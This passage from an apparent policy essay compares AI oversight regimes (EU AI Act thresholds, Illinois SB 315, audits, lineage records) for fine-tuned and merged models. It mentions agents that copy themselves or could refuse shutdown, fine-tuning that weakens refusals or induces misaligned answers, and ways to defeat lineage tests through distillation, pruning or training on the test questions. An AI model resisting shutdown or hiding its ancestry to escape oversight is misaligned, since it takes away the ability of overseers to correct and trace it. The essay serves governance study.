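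The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. These rules guard against bias, but two honest auditors can still share a faulty method. The audit also covers whether a company has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework, so an auditor could find full compliance without testing the model.

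A shared checker also reduces variety somewhat, as a shared benchmark does. A second checker with different methods would preserve more of that variety and catch more faults, but it could double the cost of checking. It therefore makes most sense for base models and for the few derived models that millions of people use.

### Which changes can spread unchecked

Checkers can't examine every change, as the example with 50 developers showed, so some changes will spread unchecked under any realistic arrangement. Whether a change is checked should depend on how much harm it could do and how many people it will reach.

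Many changes need no individual check. Outside researchers have already tested 4-bit compression, and a programmer can read and undo a change to a harness. An ordinary fine-tuned model could go online at once and be checked when its use grows. A few kinds of change need a check before anyone outside the developer gets the weights, such as training on data about dangerous viruses or building an agent that can copy itself to other machines.

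A modest testing organisation could check the widely used models. In download records covering just over five years, 2,875 models accounted for about half of Hugging Face's downloads, which averages about 550 models a year, or 11 a week. The organisation would need to count a model's descendants as well as its downloads.

This approach slows development little, since most experiments can go ahead immediately and only a model that is succeeding has to wait. It also reduces variety little, because strange models can circulate among the few people who want them. Its weakness is that somebody has to judge how risky a change is before anyone has tested it. Developers who fine-tuned chat models on ordinary instructions would have called the change harmless, yet it weakened the models' refusals. A short automatic test of every upload would catch the more obvious cases.

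For AI agents, Rana and Singh suggest asking whether the system could begin to evolve. They list five properties to assess:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances without a person
- whether prompts, memories, adapters or code persist and pass to later versions
- whether anything changes them, such as fine-tuning, merging or the system's own rewriting
- whether rewards, benchmarks, sales or the ability to avoid detection favour some versions over others
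- whether the system can act through browsers, cloud services, robots or an organisation's procedures

The derived models on Hugging Face already have several of these properties. They inherit weights, developers change those weights, and people download some models far more than others. But most of the models lack the ability to copy themselves, and people do the copying instead. A useful assessment would therefore have to count self-copying more heavily than the other properties, or it would flag a large share of the models on the site.

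Rana and Singh then propose conditions for release. No agent could obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would be signed and revocable and would run in an isolated environment. An independent system would log its riskier actions, and the developer would have to run shutdown tests specified in advance.

They call for measurable thresholds, but most of these conditions are prohibitions or design requirements without numbers. Their short letter contains no data and doesn't say how often an agent would have to pass a shutdown test. That number matters because an agent that shut down correctly in every one of 300 trials could still refuse once in every hundred. Requiring variants to be revocable would also rule out releasing such agents as open weights, because nobody can revoke a downloaded copy. That restriction would be large but defensible for agents able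 to copy themselves.

### Whom the rules reach

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the person or organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another developer's model also becomes a provider. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) said this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

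If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models classed as posing a systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. A modifier who becomes a provider normally has to document only the modification and its training data, but if the original model posed a systemic risk, the modifier also has to assess and reduce the new model's risks.

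Very few modifiers come near the threshold. Turning Covenant-72B into a chatbot took roughly 1.3% of the computing power used for its original training. Another developer doing that work would have used about a twenty-fifth of the computing power needed to become a provider. The European Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, and that it is looking ahead to larger ones.

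A relative threshold makes sense because the same fine-tuning takes more computing power on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed limit would be stricter for people who modify large models. But the amount of computing power a modifier uses is a poor guide to the harm the change could do. Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples to make GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and merging two models takes no training. Developers can also build on one another's changes. If four in a row each use 30% of the original's computing power, they use 120% in total without any of them exceeding the threshold.

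The guidelines leave some room to catch such cases, because the test is ultimately whether the model has changed significantly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that each case needs its own assessment and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also says that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without excessive regulation. According to the FAQ, the Commission would enforce providers' duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

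The EU is right to exempt most small developers who modify AI models, but its rules should cover the few who make dangerous changes. The kind of change would be a better test for identifying those few than the amount of computing power used.

Illinois's SB 315 instead focuses on the largest developers. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. From 2028, developers of these models need an annual audit if they and their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The law firm Akerman estimates that the law covers perhaps a dozen companies and says startups and downstream users are exempt.

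That is true of the audit for any company below the revenue floor, but Latham & Watkins point out that some lighter duties apply to frontier developers of any revenue. Each must publish a short report with every new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

It is less clear whether someone who modifies a frontier model has these lighter duties. Under a draft from the Illinois General Assembly, an unaffiliated person who made a derived version would have counted as a frontier developer if they met the definition for that version, and the original developer would not have. *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) deleted both provisions in May, and neither appears in the definition in *Public Act 104-0538*. The final law counts the original training and later fine-tuning together but doesn't specify what happens when an unaffiliated person does the fine-tuning.

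The law's duties may therefore apply to a student who fine-tunes a very large open-weight model. The audit requirement should not apply to such people, because few could pay for an audit and most could do little harm. A duty to report serious incidents would be reasonable even for them, since it requires nothing until an incident occurs.

California's auditor registry can help a small developer or its customers find an auditor, but it doesn't oblige anyone to hire one. According to Latham & Watkins, California's law on frontier models doesn't require an independent audit either. Leaving audits optional is about right for small developers that modify models, provided the registry includes auditors they can afford.

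The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, covers six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It doesn't cover small modifiers and would make little sense for them, since a team of four has no board.

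| Rule | Who has duties under it | Does it reach small modifiers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Providers, and modifiers who use over a third of the original computing power | Almost never |
| Illinois audit | Frontier developers with revenues above $500 million | No |
| Illinois reports on models and incidents | All frontier developers | Unclear if they modify a frontier model; otherwise no |
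| California's auditor registry | Auditors | Only as possible customers |
| White House accord | Six companies that volunteered | No |

All five place few requirements on small modifiers. This matters more because they don't reliably cover the companies that publish base models either. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of the computation in the Illinois threshold. That is also below the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, though the Commission can designate smaller models. Kimi K2.5, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, could therefore avoid the strictest duties on both sides of the Atlantic.

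This may change as models grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Unless the number of auditors also grows, the same few firms would examine most of them.

### Tracing a fault through a family of models

In a record of ancestry, each release names its parent model, or both parents if it is a merged model, and describes what the developer changed and tested. The record can identify the parent by a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if the file does. When someone finds a flaw in one model, they can search the records for its descendants and warn the developers, who can then apply a correction.

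The parent tags on Hugging Face partly serve this purpose, but developers fill them in voluntarily. If developers record 90% of links, only 59% of models have a complete record going back five generations (0.9⁵). Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep much fuller records, covering prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges and reward models.

Where a record is missing or false, a test of the weights can sometimes replace it. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, start with a suspected parent, a suspected child and the weights the parent had before its own training. They use these to construct a third model:

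third model = starting weights + parent − child

If a weight started at 0.10 and is now 0.50 in the parent and 0.46 in the child, it is 0.14 in the third model. This third model is meant to capture the parent's knowledge that the child lost or changed. If the parent and child are really related, the knowledge the child kept and the knowledge it lost should add up to the parent's.

To test this, the researchers asked all three language models the same 300 questions and collected five answers to each. Software turned the answers into lists of numbers. A small network, trained on pairs of models with known relationships, combined the child's list with the third model's and measured how closely the result matched the parent's. A score above a chosen threshold counts as evidence of descent.

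The method correctly identified 97% of descendants in a family of Llama models and misclassified 2% of unrelated models as descendants. For a Qwen family, the figures were 99% and 1%. For 20 further models from four other families, they were 98% to 99% and 1% to 3%. Twenty models is a small sample for such precise percentages, but the method clearly did better than the older one used for comparison, which misclassified 33% of unrelated models in the Llama test.

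Several things can defeat it:

- **Distillation.** A developer can train a new model on the old one's outputs, so that it inherits behaviour but no weights. In a test with image classifiers, detection fell from 99% to 76% for the best copy and 36% for the worst.
- **Pruning.** Deleting a large share of the weights hides the ancestry of language models and image generators, though it also damages them.
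- **Training on the test.** Someone who knows the questions can train a language model to answer them as an unrelated model would. Shang and colleagues say that a fresh set of questions largely solves this.
- **Distance.** In one family of image classifiers, typical scores were about 0.85 for a parent, 0.55 for a grandparent and 0.4 for a great-grandparent, while unrelated models scored below 0.2. Some lineages on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations long.

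The method also needs information that developers often don't publish. Meta never released the weights Llama 3.1 8B had before training, so the researchers treated the finished Llama as the starting point and tested only models at least two steps removed from it.

Even a 2% error rate is too high for searching a whole website. Suppose a flawed model has 100 unlabelled descendants among 10,000 models of the same design. The test would find 97 of them but also flag about 198 others, so two thirds of the flags would be wrong. The test is better suited to confirming a suspicion about one model, for example after a hospital notices that its model makes the same odd mistake as another.

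Keeping records takes little time if the training software writes them. The larger drawback is that publishing a full record with every release lets rivals copy the method, so the groups become somewhat less separate and their models less varied. Developers could instead publish only the parent model's name and hash, and give the rest of the record to a third party who would open it if a fault appeared.

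### Three designs compared

These choices combine into three broad designs. Under free release, anyone can publish any model and checking is voluntary, which is roughly how Hugging Face works now. Under central approval, one body must approve every model before release, which is close to the control that Müller and colleagues want. The third design lets groups search separately and share at intervals, with checks before a model spreads widely and earlier checks for dangerous kinds of change.

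| | Free release | Central approval | Separate search with risk-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before a few people can use a change | None | Until approval | None for most changes |
| Wait before many people can use it | None | Until approval | Until it passes a check |
| Variety of ideas | High, until everyone copies the leader | Low if one set of tests decides | High if groups also delay copying |
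| Work for checkers | Whatever volunteers choose | Every change | Popular and dangerous changes |
| Harmful change that many people would use | Spreads until someone notices | The approver may stop it | A check may stop it before most people use it |
| Change that does great harm with few users | Nothing stops it | The approver may stop it | Gets through if its developer misjudges or hides the risk |
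| Burden on small developers | Almost none | Heavy for all of them | Heavy for those that succeed |

Free release works worst when a single mistake can cause serious harm. Volunteers can expose a model that performs badly, as they did with Reflection 70B, but by then anyone could have downloaded it. Checking after release is acceptable for a disappointing chatbot, but not for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

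Central approval would stop some of those releases, but large firms could come to control it. They can lend the approver experts, send staff to every consultation and argue for tests that suit their own methods. They can also afford the checks more easily. If a check cost $200,000, a company just above Illinois's revenue floor would spend 0.04% of its revenue on it, but the price would exceed the whole budget of many small groups. Large firms might then welcome strict rules as a way to remove competitors. The approver would also have to check about 200 new Qwen derivatives a day, and every developer's releases would go through tests with the same gaps.

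The third design depends on sorting changes correctly before anyone has tested them, and a malicious developer will lie about what a model can do. Checks tied to popularity come too late if a single user can do great harm with a model. The design also relies on the websites that host models to count downloads and hold back models that haven't passed the checks. This gives those websites considerable power and doesn't cover copies shared elsewhere.

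This arrangement burdens small developers less, but a two-person team whose model suddenly became popular would have to pay for a check before earning anything. The businesses that want to use the model, or the website that profits from hosting it, could pay instead. Neither should choose the tester on its own, because both would benefit if the model passed quickly.

The third design still looks best for most derived models, because checkers spend their time where people are most exposed. Approval in advance is much easier to justify for the release of a powerful base model, because the few companies involved can afford the check and no later check can undo the release. Requiring approval from two bodies that use different methods would make a shared mistake less likely, but it would also block more good releases, since either body could veto one.
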